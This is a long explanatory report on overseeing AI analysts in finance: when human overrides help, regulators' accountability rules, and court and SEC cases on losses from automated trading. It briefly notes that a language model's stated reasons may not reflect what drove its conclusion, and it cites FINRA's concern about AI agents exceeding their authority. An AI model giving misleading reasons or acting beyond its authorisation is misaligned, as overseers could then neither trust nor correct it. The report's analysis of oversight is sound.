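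Workload affects both sides of the inequality. A tired reviewer may miss errors, which lowers *c*, or reverse good verdicts on a hunch, which raises *w*. Reviewers can also stop paying attention because the AI performs well. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, recruiters screened worse when they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

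It may also matter whether people commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's output. Yang's bankers did, but Chen's officers read the AI's report before meeting the borrower, and Costello's slider started at the machine's figure.

| Study | What the person knew beyond the machine's data | When the person saw the machine's view |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Dealings with the customer | Before deciding, as the slider's starting point |
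| Chen and colleagues | A half-hour conversation with the borrower | Before the conversation |
| Yang and colleagues | Nothing about the particular loan | After recording a first judgement |

None of these three studies varied the order, so they cannot show how much difference it makes. A practical argument for judging first is that someone who has already read a recommendation to keep Norfield will find it hard to know what they would have thought without it. A firm that records the manager's view beforehand can later see whether the manager or the AI was right when they disagreed, and whether the manager changed their mind in the right cases. The drawback is that the manager has to do some of the analysis the firm bought the AI to avoid. A firm could limit this by asking for a first judgement on only a random sample of decisions.

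### Portfolio managers who look for agreement

Investment managers can also override a model without anyone noticing. In *The Disappearing Edge*, a 2025 article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, Fabozzi, Chin, Yelnik and Liew argue that many firms combine human and machine judgement only superficially. According to Swedroe's *The Evolution of Portfolio Management*, they use the term "confirmation filtering" for managers' frequent habit of citing a model when it supports their view and ignoring it when it does not. Swedroe gives no measure of how common this is, so it is best read as an informed claim about the industry.

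A manager who does this consistently makes the same decisions as one with no model. In the earlier example, this is the reviewer who overrides in all 52 disagreements and makes 40 errors, however good the machine is. The model may still increase the manager's confidence. That would be reasonable if the manager consulted one model and took disagreement equally seriously, because the reviewer and machine in the example are right 97% of the time when they agree. But if a manager who is wrong consults three models, each independently right 90% of the time, there is a 27% chance that at least one will support the mistake.

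Such a fund's records would show very few overrides, because nobody logs a recommendation that the manager chose not to mention. Fabozzi and colleagues recommend that the manager and the quantitative team share responsibility for results, and that the firm measure their performance jointly. This works only if the firm logs every recommendation when the model produces it, including those the manager never mentions.

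### From loans to investments

Lending is a good place to study overrides because lenders make many decisions quickly. In the first column of the arithmetic table, 57% of the overrides were right. Distinguishing that share from 50% takes about 190 independent overrides, or about 1,800 decisions at the rate that reviewer overrides. The Chinese lender approved more than 28,000 loans in 2024, so it makes that many decisions within a month. A fund that reviews sixty holdings every quarter would need seven and a half years.

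Investment outcomes are also noisier. An AI analyst that predicts the direction of share prices might be right 55% of the time, which leaves 90 errors in 200 predictions. With so many errors to find, a reviewer can improve the results with only slightly more skill than someone who reverses predictions at random. A reviewer who corrects 20% of the errors but wrongly reverses 15% of the correct predictions reduces the total from 90 errors to 88.5. A gain or loss that small would be almost impossible to detect, so managers can believe for years that their overrides help without any evidence either way.

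Investment overrides are in one respect easier to judge than lending overrides. When a bank refuses a loan, it usually cannot find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the manager overrides a recommendation to keep Norfield and sells, the fund can use the later share price to calculate what it would have earned by keeping the shares. It can make the same comparison when the manager keeps shares against a recommendation to sell.

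The results on private information probably carry over in part. Much of what matters about a large listed company is public, and the law restricts trading on information that isn't. If Costello's findings apply, a manager will seldom improve on a good model for such companies. Human judgement should add more in loans to private firms and in small companies that few analysts follow. Chen and colleagues describe similar results from Cao and colleagues' research on analysts' forecasts, in which human input was more valuable for companies with hard-to-trade shares, many intangible assets, volatile earnings or a risk of financial distress. Norfield, which is close to breaching its covenant, would belong in the last group. Even for these companies, knowledge is worth acting on only if the share price does not yet reflect it, whereas a loan officer does not face that condition.

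The finding about contradictory reasons may apply less well to language models. A conventional credit model can show which variables moved its score. A language model's written reasons can be consistent without having affected its conclusion, so a reviewer who waits for a contradiction may never see one. Changing a fact and rerunning the analysis would be a better check.

A fund that wants to score its own overrides also has to decide in advance what counts as success. Costello's suppliers may have accepted late payments to win sales, and scoring them on credit alone would have counted that against them. A manager may sell Norfield because the fund needs cash for pensions, or because the client's policy limits exposure to indebted companies. Such a sale isn't necessarily a bad override if Norfield's shares then rise. The manager should therefore write down the reason at the time, so that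 later price changes don't influence the explanation.

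## Whom financial regulation holds responsible

When a manager accepts an AI analyst's recommendation, regulators hold the firm responsible for it, however much of the analysis the AI did. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Hong Kong all take this position, mostly by applying rules older than language models. They differ on whether they also hold a named person inside the firm responsible. None of them holds the AI system itself responsible. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites the Law Commission's view that AI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it.

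### Care and supervision in the United States

US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interest. The SEC said in 2019 that an adviser must understand the client's aims and investigate an investment well enough not to base advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. Brokers who recommend securities to private customers need a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in the customer's best interest.

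These duties concern how a firm reached its advice, not whether the advice turned out well. If an adviser tells the pension fund to keep Norfield and the company then breaches its covenant, the loss alone does not prove that the adviser violated its duties. A violation would be more likely if nobody had checked the debt cap, or if the firm knew that its AI analyst often confused thousands with millions. The rules do not specify how much checking is enough when a machine has read the filing.

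Regulation AC requires each published research report to carry the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects their personal views. The SEC adopted the rule in 2003 after analysts had privately disparaged shares they recommended. The analyst must be a human being. An analyst can honestly certify an AI-written conclusion after working through it and agreeing with it, but may not have formed the view they are certifying if they approved it in a few minutes.

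In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to stop brokers and advisers from using predictive technology, including AI, to influence investors for the firm's benefit and to the investors' detriment, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). An example would be an app that encouraged frequent trading because the broker earned money on each trade. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future rule would require a new proposal. The withdrawn rule dealt with conflicts of interest, so it would not have settled how carefully a firm must check a forecast that involves no such conflict.

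Under the older duties, SEC inspectors can still examine how firms use AI. Their priorities for 2027, published in October 2026, include checking whether algorithms' advice fits investors' profiles or stated strategies (National Law Review, *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, 2026). Inspectors will also compare what firms tell investors about their AI with how the systems operate.

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA was concerned about agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. It urged firms to test their models and log prompts and outputs.

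The report's wording is often permissive. If a firm uses generative AI to supervise its own business, its procedures "may consider" the model's reliability and accuracy, according to a passage quoted by DLA Piper (2025). The binding requirement is the firm's existing duty to supervise. FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, said in October 2026 that AI does not change this duty and that firms need accountable people who look at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. A customer who links their own AI agent to a brokerage account probably has less protection, because the broker has not recommended the agent's trades.

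### Bank guidance that leaves out language models

A 2011 Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, gave US banks detailed guidance on checking their models. Three bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional AI, such as a program that scores borrowers, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

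A bank that uses a language model to write its credit assessments has to rely on its general risk controls, because the guidance that covers its older scoring model doesn't cover the language model. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

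The guidance has a useful standard for reviewers, "effective challenge", which requires enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A bank that buys a model may never see its code, but sound practice still includes understanding the model's design and data and comparing its output with actual outcomes. These standards do not depend on the model being conventional, so a bank could voluntarily apply them to an AI analyst.

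### Investment advice in the European Union and Hong Kong

Under EU rules, investment firms must assess whether their advice suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce this responsibility. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a statement on AI in services to private investors. Under the statement, a firm's management body is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use a public chatbot for work without management's knowledge, so a firm cannot avoid responsibility by not checking whether its analysts use one.

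Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission gave more specific instructions in a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models. The Commission treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, it expects the firm to test how the model's answers change with the wording of a question, and to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The firm must also warn users that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong.

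A check for factual accuracy might not catch a recommendation that ignored Norfield's debt. Hong Kong firms must still make sure that advice is suitable for the client, which requires someone to consider the judgement as well as the facts.

### The named senior manager in the United Kingdom

The UK also holds senior managers personally responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager needs the FCA's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can take action against that manager, but it has to show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. A manager is therefore not automatically liable for an AI analyst's bad recommendation.

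The person who approves the Norfield recommendation is usually someone else. The firm, not the FCA, generally certifies each year that a portfolio manager is fit for the role, and the portfolio manager must act with due skill, care and diligence. The portfolio manager may have to explain why they agreed with the AI analyst, and the senior manager why the firm bought the system, how it tested it and why one person had sixty holdings to review.

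The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His review, published in July 2026, grades autonomy by the same five human roles as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer. Mills finds that the regime works well when AI assists or recommends and a person decides. Oversight becomes harder when AI prepares actions for approval. When AI acts alone within limits and the person only monitors it, meaningful human control is likely to be hard to demonstrate.

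The first difficulty may arise earlier than this suggests. Mills concedes that a person who makes decisions based on AI recommendations may need to challenge them effectively, but still counts accountability at that level as clear. It is clear in that everyone knows who is formally responsible for the decision, but real authority may already have moved to the AI analyst.

No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the regime's basic model of accountability, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples cover AI that staff use to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), so they apply to an AI analyst that only advises.

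The publication added no rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises it as advising senior managers to understand and reduce the risks in their area, ask for expertise where they lack it, and make sure that human oversight is meaningful. Some firms had installed AI tools before deciding how staff could challenge a decision or report a problem, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the findings reveal little about what the FCA expects. The advice is certainly general, and does not specify, for example, whether spending a few minutes on each holding would count as meaningful oversight.

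Parliament is also considering a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements. The bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) expected it to become law by the end of the year, though political changes made this uncertain. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA is acting on six of Mills's seven recommendations through testing and monitoring rather than further consultation.

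Someone who takes investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot may have no regulated firm to hold responsible. The FCA regulates particular activities carried out as a business, and a chatbot can influence a decision without clearly carrying out any of them. About 26% of people in Mills's consumer research trusted such tools for financial advice. Only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse if they act on such advice, according to The Paypers. Mills recommended that the FCA review the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months.

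### When a credit score is itself the decision

Most of these rules assume that a firm makes the decision and a machine helps. The EU's Court of Justice tested that assumption in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

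The case turned on Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court considered three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced its score automatically.
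- **It must affect the person significantly.** According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lender's later approval or refusal does not change this.

The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which does know, would not have had to explain it. The ruling places the duty to explain on the party that has the information, which is also the party Aghion and Tirole would expect to hold real authority.

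The ruling does not ban credit scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions, with safeguards, if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

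"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A lender that follows the score in 95% of cases may be copying it, or its staff may have examined each applicant and usually agreed. Records of what staff looked at and when they departed from the score would help to distinguish the two, but a rule that a person must click "approve" would not. The UK has since written a similar idea into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it.

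In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complicated formula would not.

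Norfield could not rely on either ruling, because the GDPR protects people, not companies, and selling its shares is not a decision about an individual. For investments, the SCHUFA case is at most an analogy, but a persuasive one, because a fund can draw as strongly on an AI analyst's recommendation as a bank does on a score.

### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also focuses on harm to individuals. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud, and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The list does not include company analysis, investment advice or portfolio management. An AI analyst that advises a fund to sell €50 million of Norfield shares is therefore not high-risk, even though a system that scores someone for a €500 loan is.

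Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior loan officer who can see that a score is wrong but cannot change the result would lack the necessary authority.

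These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses. Until then, a borrower's main protection against an automated refusal is the GDPR, as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

### The record of one recommendation

Suppose a US adviser manages the pension fund's shares. Its AI analyst puts the chance that Norfield will breach its covenant at one in three and recommends selling half the holding. The portfolio manager agrees and a trader places the order. The SEC's rules for advisers require the following:

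| Stage | What the firm must have | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the system | Written compliance procedures, reviewed every year | A chief compliance officer |
| Advice | Written communications about recommendations made or proposed | The sender and recipient |
| Order | A memorandum of the terms, date and account | The person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it |
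| Afterwards | Most of these records for at least five years | The firm |

The AI analyst cannot count as the person who recommended the trade, so the manager's name goes on the memorandum. An inspector who reads only that document cannot tell how long the manager spent on Norfield.

The rules are less clear about whether firms must keep the records that would show the difference. The SEC wrote its rule for letters and messages, and the rule does not list prompts, retrieved passages or notes passed between agents. FINRA's advice to log prompts and outputs is addressed to brokers. ESMA goes further and expects firms to document how they use AI in investment services, including data sources, algorithms and any changes to them over time. A US adviser would be wise to keep the same material, because without it the adviser could not show what the manager had seen.

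None of these rules requires the manager to explain the model's internal calculations. But the manager should be able to explain why the sale suited the fund, what the facts were, how they checked those facts, and why it was reasonable to rely on the system for the rest. They might say, for example, that Norfield's debt was 3.3 times its earnings, that the loan agreement did not allow one-off costs to be added back, and that the fund's policy limited its exposure to indebted companies. They could add that the system's earlier estimates of a breach had been about right.

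That explanation describes the manager's own reasons, so it would be sound even if nobody knew how the model had reached its answer. Copying the AI analyst's written reasons into the file would be easier but much less useful, because the manager may not be able to answer questions about them.

Firms also owe private clients an explanation. In the EU, these clients normally receive a written report on why the advice suits them. The FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain a complex system in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The regulator wants consumers to understand when a firm is using AI, what the AI does, what its limitations are and what they can do if something goes wrong.

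### Whether to name a responsible person

The main argument for naming a responsible person is that it preserves the incentive to be careful. Mills imagines a race to adopt AI in which firms put growth above everything else and treat fines as a business expense. Shareholders pay a firm's fine, but a personally accountable senior manager can lose their career, and so has reason to ask for tests, adequate staff and a way to switch the system off before signing anything.

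The incentive depends on how much the person can change:

*value of care to the manager = cost of a penalty × reduction in the chance of a penalty*

Suppose a penalty would cost the manager £400,000. If careful supervision cuts the chance of a penalty from 5% to 2%, it is worth £12,000 to the manager. If the errors come from a supplier's model that the manager can neither inspect nor alter, supervision might cut the chance only to 4.9%, which makes it worth £400. In the second case, the manager still faces a risk of almost 5% but has little reason to work harder. It would make more sense to refuse the job or refuse to use the AI.

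Elish (2019) calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on a system that had given them little practice at handling such a situation.

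A portfolio manager with sixty holdings and an AI analyst is in a similar position, because the firm relies on the manager to catch the rare serious error but leaves them little time to look for it. The senior manager who chose the system and set the workload had more control. Elish's objection therefore applies less to the UK regime than to a practice of blaming whoever signed last, as long as the FCA does pursue the senior manager.

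Mills acknowledges that individuals remain accountable even when they cannot directly control some of a model's behaviour. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that lawyers have asked the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failures. Some critics consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand, but the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect that understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

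The "reasonable steps" test protects a manager who did what was possible but was let down by a supplier. It also weakens the incentive argument somewhat, because a manager benefits from steps that a regulator will accept as reasonable, whether or not they reduce errors, and may prefer documenting a process to improving it. The evidence that human review improves decisions is mixed, so regulators would learn more from a record of how a firm's overrides of AI recommendations turned out than from proof that somebody reviewed every recommendation.

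Part of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), whom Mills cites, distinguish culpability, or deserving blame, from the duties to explain what happened and to prevent future harm. A firm can fairly require a named manager to explain the Norfield decision and improve the process even if the manager could not have prevented the error. Punishing the manager needs more justification: at a minimum, the manager should have had the time and information to judge the recommendation and the power to reject it. This is close to what US bank regulators mean by "effective challenge" and what the AI Act will require for credit scoring.

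## Who bore the loss when automated investment decisions went wrong

Four cases from 2011 to 2025 show how losses from bad automated decisions can shift between clients, firms and the people inside those firms. In two, investment firms repaid their clients after the SEC found that one had hidden an error and the other had left known weaknesses in place. The other two were private disputes about what one party had promised the other. The systems ranged from a fixed pricing program to machine learning applied to news and social media. None was a language model, so the cases are only a partial guide to how courts would treat an AI analyst.

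| Case | What went wrong | Who paid | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | A coding error disabled part of a risk model | The firm repaid $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty | Misleading clients, breach of duty, poor controls |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | An employee changed models without permission | The firm repaid $165 million and paid a $90 million penalty | Breach of duty, poor controls and supervision |
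| Tyndaris v VWM, in court in 2019 | An account traded by an AI system lost about $22 million | The investor, unless it later recovered the money | Alleged misrepresentation |
| Quoine v B2C2, 2020 | An exchange's software stopped quoting prices | The exchange owed damages, to be set later | Breach of contract |

### A coding error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a quantitative model that made investment decisions "largely without human interaction", according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). One part of the model rated companies on their earnings and valuation. Another measured risk, including risks common to shares in the same industry or country. An optimiser then weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. The group's fund managers had no other tool for making investment decisions.

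In April 2007 two programmers linked a new version of the risk model to the optimiser. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. A figure of 5% sent as 0.05 would have been read as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to the common risks, and some clients complained that their portfolios were overexposed to particular industries. Nobody had independently checked the programmers' work, and simulations did not reveal the mistake. Small language models made similar errors of scale in Nandula's tests.

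An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. A senior official told staff to keep quiet and not to inform the chief investment officer. In September the investment committee approved a change that corrected the error, but some members did not know the error existed. When a director asked about the model's poor results in October, the official replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The committee and the board had formal authority over the model but lacked the information about the error that they needed to exercise it.

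Meanwhile, the firm blamed market volatility when clients asked about their results. Its chief executive learned of the error in late November. The firm told the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day inspectors arrived, and told clients two weeks later.

The error had affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios. An outside economics firm estimated the extra risk each had carried every month and what it had cost, assuming that the client would have reinvested the missing money. Its estimate totalled $216.8 million, or about $357,000 per affected portfolio. AXA Rosenberg's companies repaid the full amount and paid the $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

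The concealment explains only part of this sum, because clients also recovered their losses from the more than two years before the employee found the error. The firm corrected it within about five months of that discovery. The SEC tied the earlier period to a separate breach, which was that the company that built the model lacked adequate procedures for developing, testing and changing the code. Some of the other charges, for misleading investors, required only negligence, not intent to deceive.

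The SEC (2011) later charged the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, with fraud for concealing the error and barred him from the securities business for life, as InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* reported. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes the cases as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model and puts the total penalties at $27.5 million. The SEC took into account that another senior executive had argued for telling the chief executive about the error when it decided how to treat him.

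### Known weaknesses at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, also uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, employees knew by March 2019 that weaknesses in some of these models could harm clients' returns. One weakness was that too many people could change the settings of models already in use. The firm did not address the weaknesses until August 2023. By then one employee had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

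The employee was Jian Wu, a model developer. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a notice of a lawsuit filed that September, alleges that he manipulated the models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. If the allegations are true, Two Sigma was also a victim. The SEC still held the firm responsible, because Two Sigma had known about the weakness that made the changes possible and had not supervised the person who made them.

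Two Sigma repaid the affected funds and accounts $165 million and agreed to a $90 million penalty, again without admitting or denying the findings. It was penalised for breaching its fiduciary duty, having inadequate compliance procedures and failing to supervise. The penalty was about 55% of the sum repaid, compared with 12% at AXA Rosenberg, where managers had actively deceived clients. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Two Sigma's penalty also covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules.

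This case is probably closest to the position of a firm with an AI analyst. Suppose the fund's adviser tests its system and finds that it often overlooks covenants in long filings, but keeps using it without an extra check. If Norfield then breaches its covenant, the test results would show that the adviser knew of the weakness. Access also matters, because an employee who can edit the AI analyst's instructions or choose which documents it reads can change its recommendations without touching the underlying model.

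### What an investor was told about K1

In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager based in Monaco, agreed to run an account for the investment company MMWWVWM (VWM). A system called K1 was to analyse news and social media in real time, predict market sentiment and generate every trading signal. VWM wanted no human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) describes the dispute that followed, based on what the two sides told the English High Court.

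Live trading began in December 2017, with positions based on a notional sum that reached $2.5 billion. VWM soon lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, and demanded that Tyndaris stop trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

The loss was under 1% of the notional sum at its peak, so its size alone is weak evidence of the system's quality. The parties argued instead about how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it and whether the firm had enough expertise to run it. Tyndaris had told VWM that K1 had been tested extensively on past data and in live markets. Its lawyers denied that it had exaggerated K1's abilities and said it had never guaranteed a profit, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*.

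One disagreement was over stop losses, which are instructions to close a position once it has lost a set amount. K1 was supposed to set these as well. But Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, told Financial Advisor that it was designed only to produce two kinds of signal about market sentiment, not to decide on stop losses. If he was right, an important protection against large losses did not come from K1.

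Investors can hardly discover this without help. Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for a German firm, told the magazine that investors like him "can't judge the codes". They have to rely on the manager's description, so if it is false, the manager may have to bear the loss even if the trades were honest mistakes.

The court was also due to consider whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager and how much human intervention was appropriate. VWM had asked for no human intervention, so it could not easily complain that Tyndaris failed to intervene, though the request would not excuse poor testing beforehand.

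The trial was due in mid-2020 unless the parties settled. It is unclear how the dispute ended or whether VWM got any of its money back. The law firm Simmons & Simmons thought a court was unlikely, in the short term, to be impressed by a defence that other managers might try, that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of cause and effect between the manager and the loss.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

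Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Its own software placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the continual offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. B2C2, a trading company, used a separate program that also set prices and placed orders without human involvement. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal judgment, describes what happened when Quoine's program stopped working.

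On 13 April 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing software, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. The software placed no new orders in the ether-bitcoin market, and the existing orders ran out over six days. Using the few remaining prices, Quoine's risk controls calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was available.

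When B2C2's program found too few orders to calculate a price, it used a fallback price and offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, the two customers paid 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. A contract can be void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. No person at B2C2 had agreed to the trades, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted. They chose that of the programmer, Maxime Boonen. His program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input.

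The trial judge accepted that Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and had never seriously thought anyone would pay it. He had lowered it twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He also knew nothing of the fault at Quoine until after the trades. The appeal court's majority agreed that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. It rejected a further claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The amount of damages was left to a later stage.

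The trial judge had looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the appeal court widened this to what the programmer knew at any time up to the moment the contract was made. A mistake would count if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that.

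Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020). He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the price. Under that approach, what the programmer had in mind matters much less.

The majority's test fits a language model poorly, because an AI agent can respond differently to the same input and its developer does not choose a price or foresee a particular order. Simmons & Simmons pointed out after the first judgment that a less predictable system might lead to a different result. A court might look at the person who wrote the agent's instructions or kept it running, instead of the developer. The longer period would help, because an investor who noticed an agent offering absurd prices and left it switched on would have acquired the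 relevant knowledge before the trade.

### How contracts divide a loss

Under Quoine's terms, users traded at their own risk, and the company accepted no responsibility for losses they suffered by using the exchange. This placed most losses on customers, but the agreement also stated that a completed order was "irreversible", so Quoine was liable when it reversed the trades.

Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". It also claimed a right to change its terms without notice. The trial judge held that the risk statement had never become part of the agreement, and the appeal court agreed that nothing in the contractual documents allowed Quoine to cancel. An exchange or broker that wants to undo an AI agent's absurd trades therefore needs a clear right to do so in the contract.

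If an AI agent linked to a customer's brokerage account makes a bad trade, terms like Quoine's would usually leave the customer with the loss. The broker has carried out the order it received, and the other party to the trade has a valid contract. The customer's remaining option would be a claim against whoever supplied the agent.

Professional investors have a longer chain of contracts, in which the client has a contract with the adviser and the adviser has one with the supplier of the AI analyst. According to Simmons & Simmons, an investment manager that has bought or licensed an AI system is still likely to owe its customers reasonable care and skill. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at the fees paid over a recent period.

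Suppose the pension fund loses 5 million on Norfield after following its adviser's recommendation. The adviser promised reasonable care, not a particular return, and the supplier's contract limits its liability to a year's fees of 200,000. The likely division of the loss is as follows:

| What went wrong | Supplier pays | Adviser pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was wrong, but everyone kept their promises | 0 | 0 | 5 million |
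| The adviser carelessly failed to check the debt cap | 0 | 5 million | 0 |
| The software did not work as promised, and the adviser should have noticed | 200,000 | 4.8 million | 0 |
| The software did not work as promised, but a careful adviser could not have noticed | 0 | 0 | 5 million |

In the last case, the supplier has broken its contract but may owe the client nothing, because the client has no contract with the supplier and the adviser has no loss of its own to claim. The law in some countries may give the client another way to claim, and a large client can ask for better terms in advance. Otherwise, the supplier pays least, even though it built the faulty system.

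Insurance could spread the cost. Simmons & Simmons expected demand for insurance of AI systems to grow, and thought insurers' conditions might eventually set the standard for testing. An adviser in the third case would have good reason to buy such a policy, since the adviser bears 96% of a loss that began with someone else's software.

### Recent cases that mention AI

Many newer lawsuits concern what companies have said about AI. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) counted 34 AI-related shareholder class actions since 2023, 12 of them filed in the first half of 2025. Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026), in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, group the allegations into exaggerated claims about AI, undisclosed risks or limitations, and algorithm failures. The plaintiffs had bought shares in companies that use or sell AI, and were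 not clients who had lost money by following an AI system's advice.

Other cases are closer to ordinary fraud. Bishop (2025), in *Fake Hedge Funder Pleads Out To $5M AI Trading Scam*, reported that the head of Tadrus Capital admitted in February 2025 to lying to people who invested more than $5 million in his supposedly AI-powered hedge fund. He had promised guaranteed double-digit returns. The founders of Zerebro, a cryptocurrency project, face a proposed class action accusing them of promoting fake AI and manipulating token prices, according to ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death*.

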